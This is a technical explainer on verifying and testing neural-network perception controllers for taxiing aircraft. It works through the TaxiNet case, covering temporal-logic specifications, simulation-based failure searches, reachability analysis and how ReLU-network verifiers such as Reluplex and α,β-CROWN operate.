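# Runtime assurance and the limits of formal verification for neural-network controllers, with aircraft taxiing as the example

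## The taxiing system and what a guarantee about it consists of

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a specification in every case the model allows. A specification is a requirement precise enough for a program to decide whether a run satisfies it. Formal verification suits conventional software but only partly covers neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a training program sets by working through examples. No engineer writes down beforehand what the function should return for each input, and when the input is a camera image, nobody can even list the inputs that might occur. Because engineers cannot fully prove the network correct, runtime assurance adds a trusted monitor that limits or replaces its commands during operation.

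The problem is acute in aviation because learned components do not fit the idea behind civil certification. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, describes certification as based on the idea that developers completely specify and verify a component's behaviour before it operates.

Much of the research on both methods has used the small task of keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway or taxiway. Pilots do this largely by eye. An autonomous aircraft would rely mainly on GPS, but Staudinger, Callahan and colleagues (2021), in *Aircraft positioning on a taxiway*, a Boeing patent filed in December 2018, point out that even the best GPS has limited accuracy and can lose its signal through weather or interference. They propose cameras on the wings and a neural network that estimates how far the aircraft is from the line. The task also appeals to researchers because two numbers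 describe the aircraft's situation well enough to steer by and the edge of the runway is an obvious limit, yet the controller still has to work from camera images.

### One cycle of the loop

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) analysed a version of the taxiing system simple enough to work through by hand. In the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolls down runway 04 of Grant County International Airport at a constant 5 m/s (18 km/h).

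A camera on the right wing takes a picture of the runway, and software crops and shrinks it. From this image, the perception network estimates the cross-track error (CTE), which is the sideways distance in metres between the aircraft and the centreline, and the heading error (HE), which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A steering law converts the two estimates into a steering angle, the aircraft rolls on, and the next picture shows the runway from its new position. This cycle is called the closed loop. Each picture depends on earlier steering, so a bad estimate changes the images the network receives later.

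Katz and colleagues describe the motion with two equations, in which the arrow means "takes the new value":

p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v / L) Δt tan φ

Here p is the CTE, θ is the HE, v is the taxi speed (5 m/s), L is the wheelbase, or distance between the front and back wheels (5 m), Δt is the length of a time step in seconds, and φ is the steering angle. According to the top equation, an aircraft that points away from the line drifts away from it. The bottom one gives the rate at which turned wheels swing the heading round. The steering law is

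φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p and θ stand for the network's estimates, not the true values.

Suppose the aircraft is 3 m off the line on the positive side and pointing straight along it, and both estimates are perfect. Then φ = −0.74 × 3 − 0.44 × 0 = −2.22°. (The angles must be in degrees, because 2.22 radians would be a steering angle of 127°.) Since v / L is 5 / 5, or 1 per second, the heading changes by tan(−2.22°) = −0.0388 radians per second, or about 2.2° per second towards the line.

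In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the motion equations advance in steps of 0.05 s, while the steering angle changes once a second and stays fixed in between. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) uses the same control law at the same rate. After twenty steps, or one second, the aircraft in the example is about 2.91 m from the line, with a heading of −2.22°. The steering angle computed from the next picture is about −1.2°, roughly half the previous one, because the heading term has begun to cancel the distance term. The two terms balance once the nose points inward by about 1.7° for each metre of offset. From there the aircraft eases back to the line instead of swinging across it.

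That is how the loop behaves with perfect estimates. Suppose instead that the network places the aircraft 1 m too far to the positive side in every picture. The steering settles when the *estimated* CTE is zero, which happens when the true CTE is −1 m. The aircraft then runs parallel to the centreline, a metre off, and nothing in the loop corrects it. Errors that vary from one picture to the next do less harm because they partly cancel. The network's average error on a set of photographs is therefore a poor guide to where the aircraft will end up.

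The equations are also much simpler than the motion of a real aircraft. In them, speed is constant, there is no wind, the tyres never slip and the wheels turn to each new steering angle instantly.

### One name, several networks

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes TaxiNet as an experimental system that Boeing developed for Assured Autonomy, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers on the team a copy without telling them which images it had used for training, so they had no advance hint of where the gaps were. Collins Aerospace worked in the same programme with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, and built a runtime assurance demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. The name TaxiNet dates from 2018 or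 earlier, since *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 submission on "X-TaxiNet". All of this was prototype work, and *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) still described the system as experimental.

Several networks have since been named "TaxiNet," but they have little in common beyond their task. Knowing how a network is built helps in comparing them. A network consists of layers of units. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function whose graph bends. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

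The bend in the ReLU function lets a network represent complicated functions, but it also makes proofs computationally demanding. Each ReLU unit either passes its number on or outputs zero. With 32 units there are at most 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion, and each extra unit doubles that maximum. Within any one combination, the whole network reduces to linear arithmetic.

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) deliberately kept the Stanford network to 32 ReLU units so that a verification tool could handle it quickly. Most of the simplification happens before the image reaches the network. Their software takes a colour image of 200×360 pixels, crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to grey and divides it into 128 squares. It replaces each square with the average of its 16 brightest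 pixels, which preserves the painted markings, then shifts all the values so that the mean brightness is always 0.5, to protect against changes in the light. The result is an 8×16 grey image, or 128 numbers. Sixteen ReLU units process this image in patches, followed by two layers of eight units each.

Katz and colleagues analysed this network with their own steering law, whose coefficients differ from those Julian and colleagues had used to combine the two estimates into a rudder command. The network is still used as a test problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that joins Katz and colleagues' controller to the network they built to generate its input images.

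Păsăreanu and colleagues studied a Boeing network whose input is a colour image of 360×200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, used a much deeper network from an industrial partner, with the same image size. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a network that sorts each image into one of 15 coarse positions instead of estimating distances and angles.

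| Study | Input image | Network | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and colleagues; Katz and colleagues | 8×16, grey | 3 hidden layers, 32 ReLU units | CTE and HE |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | 360×200, colour | 24 layers, with ELU units (a smoother relative of the ReLU) | CTE and HE |
| Asaadi and colleagues | 360×200, colour | about 100 layers, over 2 million adjustable numbers | CTE and HE |
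| *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* | 240×320, colour | MobileNetV2, a standard compact design | one of 15 classes |

A result about one of these networks does not carry over to another, because their inputs and weights differ and they will make mistakes in different places. Even the methods do not always transfer. Păsăreanu and colleagues could not apply off-the-shelf checks to the Boeing network, partly because of its ELU units and partly because they had no access to its training data. The rest of the control loop varies too. Asaadi and colleagues use a conventional controller that also responds to the build-up and rate of change of the error, while the model of Păsăreanu and colleagues allows only three actions (left, right and straight on). The claim "TaxiNet is safe" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the network, the steering and the aircraft.

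### System, environment, specification

A complete guarantee specifies the system, its requirements and its environment, which Fremont and colleagues list as the things a rigorous design method has to model. Naming the network and the steering specifies only the system. The guarantee has the form "for everything this environment can do, this system satisfies this specification". Changing any of the three parts makes it a different claim, which needs its own evidence.

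In the taxiing benchmark of Akinwande and colleagues, the system is the small Stanford network together with the steering law and the motion equations. The specification is that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading error of at most 10°, stays within 10 m of the centreline for 320 steps (16 seconds). Other studies use other limits, from Boeing's 1.5 m to the 8 m half-width of a taxiway. The environment is everything that can make two pictures taken from the same position differ, plus any outside force on the aircraft, which the benchmark sets to zero.

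The environment is the hardest of the three to define. The network and the steering law are code, and the specification fits on one line, but nobody has a formula for every image the camera could take of a runway. Katz and colleagues therefore trained an image model, which generates the images possible in each state and serves as a mathematical substitute for the camera and the scene. They used 10,000 simulator images from a single 200-metre stretch of one runway, and left other weather and other times of day for later work. Five years later, Akinwande and colleagues built a more faithful image model. They state that their guarantees hold for the system with the model in place of the camera, and that no formal result connects the model to the camera.

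Engineers have a separate name for the conditions in which they intend a system to work, such as light, weather and runway type. They call these the operational design domain (ODD). Fremont and colleagues did not use the term, but the range of conditions they chose for their tests comes close to one:

- any time between 6 am and 6 pm
- six cloud types, from clear to stormy, with rain where the clouds allow it
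- a starting point up to 2,000 m along the runway, up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30° off its direction

This is far wider than the 200 metres that the image model of Katz and colleagues is based on. A proof about an image model covers an ODD only if the model can produce every picture that could occur in the ODD, and this has to be shown separately. The ODD also leaves some things out. For example, Asaadi and colleagues treat obstacles on the runway as a separate safety question, so their measure of assurance does not cover a vehicle on the runway. An environment assumption is any statement about the surroundings, or the people in them, on which a guarantee depends.

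Even with all three parts in place, the evidence for a claim can take quite different forms:

- A test result records what happened in the runs that somebody tried; Julian and colleagues simulated 400 runs under four cloud conditions, and after 20 seconds the heading error was below 2° in every one.
- A counterexample is a single run that violates the specification, such as the ones Fremont and colleagues found on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow crossed the picture.
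- A proof covers every run that the model allows, including all those that nobody simulated.
- A probability bound limits the chance of a violation, usually on the assumption that the images met in operation resemble the ones in the test set.
- Runtime enforcement leaves open whether the network is right and has a monitor hand control to a simple backup in time; in the demonstration that Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) outlines, the monitors had to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it needlessly.

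These can support opposite conclusions without contradicting each other. After their 400 clean runs, Julian and colleagues searched for small pixel changes that would push the aircraft off course. They found a sequence that took it more than 10 m from the centreline in 26 steps, although no pixel changed by more than 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. A year later, Katz and colleagues proved that the same network, with a different steering law, keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting states. Their environment included every picture that their image model could generate, but no added pixel-level disturbances.

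## The centreline requirement as a formula and the failures that simulation finds

"Keep the aircraft on the centreline" is too vague for a program to decide whether a run passes. Researchers have turned the phrase into several different specifications, and the same run can pass some and fail others.

### Four requirements for one task

Boeing's main requirement was that TaxiNet keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline at all times. Fremont and colleagues also wanted to start the aircraft up to 8 m off the line, which would violate this requirement immediately. For those tests they wrote a weaker version, in which the aircraft has 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m of the line and must then stay there.

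Păsăreanu and colleagues used limits that their industrial partner had derived from the size of the taxiway. The aircraft must never be more than 8 m from the centreline or point more than 35° away from the centreline's direction, since it would be hard to manoeuvre back from a larger angle. Katz and colleagues required that the aircraft never leave the runway and that the controller guide it towards the middle.

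Let d be the distance from the line in metres, on either side, and h the size of the heading error in degrees. The requirements then look like this:

| Short name | Formula |
|---|---|
| Strict | □(d ≤ 1.5) |
| Settling | ◇[0,10] □(d ≤ 1.5) |
| Taxiway | □(d ≤ 8) and □(h ≤ 35) |
| Runway | □(d < 10) and ◇[0,10] □(d ≤ 2) |

The 10 m in the runway requirement comes from *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022), which studied the same runway. The 2 m and the 10-second deadline are invented for illustration, because Katz and colleagues stated their requirement in words.

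The requirement is written in Metric Temporal Logic (MTL), a language for statements about how quantities change over time. The box □ means "at every moment from now on", and the diamond ◇ means "at some moment from now on". Numbers after the diamond set the time window, so ◇[0,10] means "at some moment in the next 10 seconds".

The order of the symbols matters. ◇□(d ≤ 1.5) means that the aircraft eventually comes within 1.5 m of the centreline and stays there. □◇(d ≤ 1.5) means only that it always comes back within 1.5 m eventually, so an aircraft that weaves across the line forever would satisfy it. The deadline also matters because, without one, ◇□(d ≤ 1.5) holds for a 30-second recording whenever the aircraft is within 1.5 m of the line at the last instant.

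### Scoring a run

A search for failures works better with a number than with the yes or no that a formula gives. This number is the robustness value ρ, which measures how far a run is from the border between passing and failing. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it.

The calculation starts from the margin at a single moment. For the condition d ≤ 1.5, the margin is 1.5 − d. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, because one bad moment is enough to fail. "Eventually" takes the largest, because one good moment is enough to pass. For the strict and settling requirements this gives

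ρ(strict) = min over all t of (1.5 − d(t))

ρ(settling) = max over s from 0 to 10 of [ min over t ≥ s of (1.5 − d(t)) ]

In the second expression, the inner minimum covers fewer moments as s gets later, so it never decreases, and s = 10 always gives the largest value. The settling requirement therefore ignores the first 10 seconds and applies the strict requirement to the rest.

In an invented 30-second run, the aircraft starts 5 m off the centreline, closes in, drifts out again when its own shadow crosses the camera image, and then recovers. The heading error never exceeds 9°, and the largest distances from the line occur at the moments listed.

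| Time (s) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the line (m) | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

| Requirement | Calculation | ρ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.5 − 5.0 | −3.5 m | violated |
| Settling | 1.5 − 1.9 | −0.4 m | violated |
| Taxiway | 8 − 5.0 and 35 − 9 | 3.0 m and 26° | satisfied |
| Runway | 10 − 5.0 and 2 − 1.9 | 5.0 m and 0.1 m | satisfied |

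The run violates the strict requirement because of its starting position, which is not the controller's fault. It also violates the settling requirement, because the controller lets the aircraft drift at 20 seconds. The run satisfies the taxiway requirement, so checking that requirement alone would not reveal the drift. It satisfies the runway requirement by 10 cm, but would violate it if "the middle" meant 1.5 m instead of 2 m. A success rate therefore means little without the formula used to calculate it.

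The taxiway row also shows a weakness of ρ. When a requirement has two parts, ρ is usually the smaller of their two values, but here one is in metres and the other in degrees. Somebody has to decide how many degrees are as bad as a metre, or report both values.

### What the formulas leave out

All four requirements concern only the aircraft's own position and heading. An aircraft that stays parked on the centreline satisfies them all, and so does one that follows the centreline perfectly into a fuel truck or across a hold line (the painted line where a crew must wait for clearance).

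The formulas are only indirectly linked to safety. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) separates the taxiing task's functional objective, keeping the CTE and HE within bounds, from its safety objective, which is to avoid running off the side of the runway. Exceeding the permitted offset is then a hazard that could lead to that accident, and how easily it does so depends on the conditions. The paper's example is an aircraft taxiing on a wet runway at dusk at 25 knots, about two and a half times the simulated Cessna's 5 m/s.

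Some of the omitted requirements are easy to write as formulas, such as □(distance to the nearest vehicle > 20 m). But checking this one would require a simulation that includes other vehicles, and TaxiNet estimates nothing about them.

The condition "the image shows a runway" is harder to write as a formula. Most guarantees need a condition like this, because nobody expects the network to steer correctly from images of anything else. Katz and colleagues point out that writing it down would mean defining every combination of pixel values that looks like a runway. The simulator reports the distance d at each moment, and a program can compare it with 1.5, but no such number exists for "looks like a runway". A program that judged whether an image looks like a runway would probably be another trained network, with errors of its own.

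Simulation avoids this problem because an engineer can describe the scene with a few numbers, such as the time of day and the cloud cover, and the simulator draws the image from them.

### How VerifAI looked for failures

Falsification is an automated search for a case in which the system violates its specification. Fremont and colleagues used Scenic and VerifAI for this search. Scenic is a programming language in which a short program defines a range of scenes and how likely each one is. VerifAI is a toolkit that picks scenes, starts simulations and records the scores.

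Their Scenic program varied the aircraft's sideways offset, distance along the runway and heading, as well as the cloud type, rain and time of day, within the ranges given earlier. Two thirds of the scenes were dry, with all cloud types equally likely. The rest had rain and used only cloud types that could produce it. The team chose the ranges so that a well-steered aircraft could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds.

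Each test went as follows:

1. VerifAI chose a value for every parameter.
2. A plug-in set up that scene in X-Plane.
3. TaxiNet steered for 30 seconds, while X-Plane drew the pictures and calculated the aircraft's motion.
4. VerifAI computed ρ for the settling requirement and stored it in a table beside the six parameter values.

VerifAI can choose the next scene at random or from a Halton sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling does. It can also use earlier scores to guide the choice. For example, its cross-entropy sampler gradually raises the probability of scenes similar to those that have scored worst. For this kind of search, ρ is more useful than a pass or fail result because a near miss shows where to look next.

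Random sampling was enough to find failures in TaxiNet. In more than 4,000 random runs, it satisfied the settling requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway. These percentages depend on the mix of scenes in the Scenic program. They would be different at an airport where it rarely rains, and they are not estimates of how often the system would fail in service.

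### Finding the causes

The failure rate alone gives an engineer nothing to fix. Fremont and colleagues therefore plotted ρ against each parameter in turn.

TaxiNet did well in the late morning but failed consistently in the early morning, which the team put down to dim light. Distance along the runway mattered only between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where the aircraft veered right off the runway, with ρ near −30. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 m, and in the simulated pictures both the centreline and the edge markings are hard to make out there.

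The effect of cloud was more puzzling. At 8 am, performance was much worse under heavy cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it was worse under a clear sky. Brightness could not explain this, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. The team compared pictures from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. The shadow is barely visible under cloud.

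To test whether shadows caused the afternoon fluctuations, the team used a new Scenic program that kept the sky clear and varied only the time of day. They ran it once as usual and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane. The fluctuations disappeared without shadows. This is much stronger evidence than the plots, because only the shadows differed between the two runs.

In a second experiment, the team reran the failed cases with the true CTE and HE in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft satisfied the requirement every time. The steering law was therefore adequate in those cases, and the network's estimates had caused the failures.

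### Retraining, and a setback

Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network with new images from X-Plane, keeping the training set the same size. They tried several ways of choosing the images.

| Version of TaxiNet | Satisfies the settling requirement | Leaves the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New images chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| New images spread by a Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
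| Extra images near the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

With the randomly chosen images, performance became steady across the day and for every cloud type. The intersection remained a problem, so for the last version the team increased the share of images taken between 1,200 and 1,600 m from 20% to 50%. The aircraft then rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. This network did worse than the previous two versions on the rest of the runway, but the gain at the intersection was large enough to improve the overall result.

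In one attempt to improve the 82% network, the team trained it further with 20% more images, all from around the intersection, and its success rate fell to 73%. Adding 20% more general images instead raised the rate to 85%, so the extra training alone does not explain the drop. A network uses the same weights in all conditions, so adjusting them for one stretch of runway can worsen its estimates on another. An engineer who patches a known failure therefore has to rerun all the other tests.

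The improved scores also somewhat overstate how well the new networks perform, because Fremont and colleagues drew the new training images from much the same range of scenes as the tests, on the same runway and in the same simulator. Even so, they say a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

### Searching for the likeliest disturbance

VerifAI varied only the scene. Julian and colleagues kept the scene fixed and searched for small pixel changes that push the aircraft off course. Their method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the *most likely* sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

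The search is hard because even the small 8×16 image has 128 pixels, and each can change at every step. Julian and colleagues reduced this to choosing, at each step, the maximum size of the disturbance and whether it should push the steering left or right. A verification tool called Marabou then finds the pixel changes within that limit that move the steering the most in that direction. A search program explores sequences of these choices.

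At each step, the search program receives a reward of log p(a), where p(a) is the assumed probability of the disturbance a. These rewards add up to the log probability of the whole sequence. If the run ends without a failure, the program receives a large penalty, which grows with the aircraft's distance from failure. The program therefore learns first to cause a failure, and then to cause it with more likely disturbances.

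The 26-step failure described earlier occurred with the disturbance to each pixel limited to 0.028. With a limit of 0.027, the search found no failure. At 0.040, constantly pushing the steering in the same direction drove the aircraft off the taxiway in 11 steps. At 0.035, a constant push was not enough, but the search found a less obvious failure in which the aircraft turned right and then sharply left off the edge. When the team replaced Marabou with 5,000 random disturbances per picture, at the same limit of 0.035, the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the centreline.

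The result also pointed to a cause. The worst disturbances darkened the lines at the edge of the taxiway, and they had the most effect when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When Julian and colleagues replayed the disturbances from different starting points, only the runs that crossed in a gap reached the edge.

"Most likely" here means most likely under an assumed bell curve for the size of the disturbance. Nobody measured these probabilities on a real camera, and dirt or glare is unlikely to form the worst possible pattern second after second. Fremont and colleagues stress that their own counterexamples, such as an afternoon shadow, could easily arise in the real world, unlike pixel-level ones. The pixel search is better at showing which parts of the picture the network depends on.

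### Computing all the failing starts at once

Both searches run the simulator forward from a chosen start. Chakraborty and Bansal instead worked backwards from the edge of the runway to compute the backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the aircraft ends up off the runway.

They laid a grid over the aircraft's offset, heading and distance along the runway, with 101 values of each, or about a million states. For each state X-Plane drew one picture, and the network and steering law turned it into a steering command. With a command for every grid point, the rest is a calculation that needs no more pictures. It rests on a rule for V, the smallest distance to the runway's edge over the whole run from a given state:

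V(state) = min( distance to the edge now, V(next state) )

If V is zero or negative, the aircraft leaves the runway. V is the robustness ρ of the requirement □(d < 10), computed for every starting state at once. The program computes each state's value from that of the next state, so it never has to simulate a complete run. The analysis took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid point would have taken about 67.5 days.

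They repeated the calculation with perfect estimates instead of the network's. Some starts still fail, such as those close to the edge with the nose pointing outwards. Fremont and colleagues saw no failures with true positions because their range of starts excluded such cases. The difference between the two tubes is due to the network's errors.

In morning simulations that started from certain positions about 110 m along the runway, the aircraft followed a marking at the side of the runway as if it were the centreline, and left the runway. It taxied normally when Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the image with a runway-coloured patch, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see. From some starting positions 190 m along the runway, the aircraft taxied normally in the morning but failed at night, because the centreline there was too dim. The region of starting positions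 that led to failure was also larger on the right of the centreline than on the left, because the camera on the right wing captures less of the runway from that side.

The tube is still an approximation because it relies on one picture per grid point and on interpolation between the points, so it could miss a narrow failure. The number of pictures is a further limit, since each additional parameter with 101 values would multiply it by 101.

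To reduce the computation, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, trained a neural network to represent the tube. A single network covers morning, evening and night, each with clear and overcast skies, but the failures it finds depend on how well it approximates the tube. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) instead computes the tube for all perception errors up to a given size. The result no longer depends on one picture per state, provided that the real errors stay within the bound.

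Other recent work tries to learn more from each simulation. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) treats the search for a failure as a route-planning problem whose destination is a violation. Robotics already has good algorithms for planning routes, and the paper's method did better than the alternatives on a simulated car that avoids obstacles. *SAVER* (2024) returned to the taxiing task with random noise on every pixel. In 381 runs starting 5 m from the centreline, the aircraft did not meet the required 90% likelihood of getting within 1 m of the line over the next 100 m.

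### Why a search that finds nothing proves nothing

A counterexample proves that the system can violate the requirement, at least in simulation, but a search that finds none does not rule out violations in the runs it did not try. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that VerifAI can find counterexamples but cannot give guarantees.

Random simulation can easily miss a failure like the side-marking one. Chakraborty and Bansal needed 145 random simulations on average to find it once. At that rate, 100 runs miss it about half the time, and 400 runs miss it about 6% of the time. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 runs, 4,000 runs have a 96% chance of missing it.

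Guided searches are more likely to find failures, but they can also miss some kinds. When Fremont and colleagues ran the cross-entropy sampler on a retrained TaxiNet, it placed about 95% of its samples between 1,200 and 1,600 m along the runway. That was the right region to search, but a sampler that concentrates on one kind of failure tests few cases of the others. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measured this effect in simulated traffic. Compared with a large random sample, the cross-entropy method produced too many failures of rare kinds and too few of some common ones.

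A search also cannot find a failure that depends on something it does not vary, however many runs it includes. Fremont and colleagues varied six parameters, but not puddles, dirt on the lens or the choice of runway. They at first included a tyre mark on the runway too, but dropped it when it made almost no difference to TaxiNet. Even within the chosen parameters, covering the cases between the runs requires a proof over every image a model can generate, since a statistical bound can only limit how often those cases fail.

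### How far to trust simulated pictures

Every taxiing failure described so far happened in the X-Plane simulator, and Julian and colleagues left a trial with a real aircraft for later work. Simulation gives false confidence if its conditions are easier than real ones, and it raises false alarms if it renders things that no real camera would see.

The best evidence about how well such simulation results carry over to the real world comes from cars. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used Scenic and VerifAI to test a self-driving car turning right while a hesitant pedestrian crosses the road. The requirement was □(distance > 2.5 m), with distance measured between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. They ran 1,294 simulations in a detailed digital copy of a Californian test track, and about 2% violated the requirement. They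 then repeated seven of the cases in 23 runs on the real track, with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

Of the eight track runs based on unsafe simulations, five (62.5%) were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 based on safe simulations, 14 (93.3%) were safe. The exception was a near miss in which the distance shrank to 1.94 m, compared with 5.85 m in the simulation. So the simulator was good at identifying cases worth testing, although 23 runs of one manoeuvre are a small sample.

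The simulator was much worse at predicting what the car would do. Fremont, Kim and colleagues compared the simulated and real paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst mismatch between two timed paths and treats a second of delay as equal to a metre of displacement. The mismatch ranged from 5 to 11. A pass in simulation carries over to reality only if its margin, ρ, is larger than the mismatch, and the best margin among the seven simulated cases was 3.45 m. The simulator would have to be far more accurate for a runway, where the strict requirement allows 1.5 m in all. The team concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car.

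Six years later the evidence is still limited. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality for road vehicles. Most try to reduce the gap, mainly by making traffic scenarios and sensor data more realistic. Only 61 report measures of more than one of the following: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Even those do not establish which differences change a test's verdict, so having more realistic images does not prove that a test is more reliable. Image generators may not help much either. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that they sometimes ignore details of the requested scene and do badly on rare conditions, which testers most want.

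Engineers can look for a simulated failure in real recordings, which is cheaper than using a test track. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that takes a scene described in Scenic and finds matching stretches of recorded, labelled sensor data. Engineers can then run their system on those stretches to see whether the failure persists. For TaxiNet, this would mean collecting wing-camera footage from clear afternoons and checking whether the estimated CTE goes wrong as the shadow crosses the frame. If the search returns nothing, the recordings do not contain the scene, which is useful to know before training on them. Because recorded footage does not respond to steering, this check can confirm that the network's estimate is wrong at a given moment, but not whether the error would have taken the aircraft off the runway.

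## What can be proved about the neural network by itself

A proof can cover the cases that lie between simulated runs. The simplest proofs leave out the camera, the steering and the aircraft, and treat the network as a mathematical function f. A verifier is a program that takes the network, a set P of inputs and a set Q of forbidden outputs, and decides whether any input in P produces an output in Q. If one does, the verifier returns it as a counterexample; otherwise, it has proved that no input in P produces a forbidden output, even though P usually contains infinitely many inputs. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh et al., 2024) defines the problem this way.

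A verifier can run out of time or return "unknown". It is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time.

### Splitting into cases

The methods are easiest to compare on a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 0.6. This holds because y is the distance between x and 0.5, which is at most 0.5. The verifier has to prove it from the weights.

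A unit is on when it passes its number through and off when it outputs zero, which gives four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Possible x | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0.5 to 1 | x − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| off | on | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 − x | 0.5 |
| on | on | only 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| off | off | only 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In no case does y exceed 0.6, so the requirement holds. Finding the largest y within a case is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves quickly. With 300 units, however, there can be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

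Reluplex, which Guy Katz (not the Katz of the taxiing study) and colleagues published in 2017, avoids most of these cases. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables and at first allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then corrects these mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repeated corrections fail. Marabou, its 2019 successor, can also run on several processors and calculates bounds to rule out cases early. Julian and colleagues used Marabou to find their worst pixel changes.

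### Bounding the output

Bound propagation starts from the range of the input and works out a range for every unit, layer by layer, without splitting the problem into cases. In the example, x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 0.5, as does the second's. Adding the two ranges gives y ≤ 1.

This bound is sound but too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6. The first unit reaches 0.5 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0, so they can never both be at their maximum. Interval arithmetic does not capture this dependence because it keeps only each unit's range.

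A better version keeps the connection by bounding each unit with a straight line. If a unit's input z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Here l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so the bound is 0.5z + 0.25. This is 0.5x for the first unit and 0.5 − 0.5x for the second. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 0.5, which is exact. Bounds for larger networks are rarely exact, because the gaps between the lines and the real ReLU functions accumulate from layer to layer.

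### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier computes a bound and, if the bound is too loose, splits the problem in two and bounds each part separately. Splitting the example at x = 0.5 makes even interval arithmetic exact. For x from 0 to 0.5, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 0.5, so y ≤ 0.5. For x from 0.5 to 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 0.5, so again y ≤ 0.5.

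Splitting the input range works well for networks with only a few inputs. For images with thousands of pixels, tools usually split on a unit instead, and check the case where it is on separately from the case where it is off.

α,β-CROWN, the best-known tool of this type, adds two refinements. It adjusts the slopes of the bounding lines to make the bounds as tight as possible (the α), and it feeds the conditions created by each split back into the bounds (the β). It also processes many branches at once on a graphics processor.

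### NP-completeness

Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case. A fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all.

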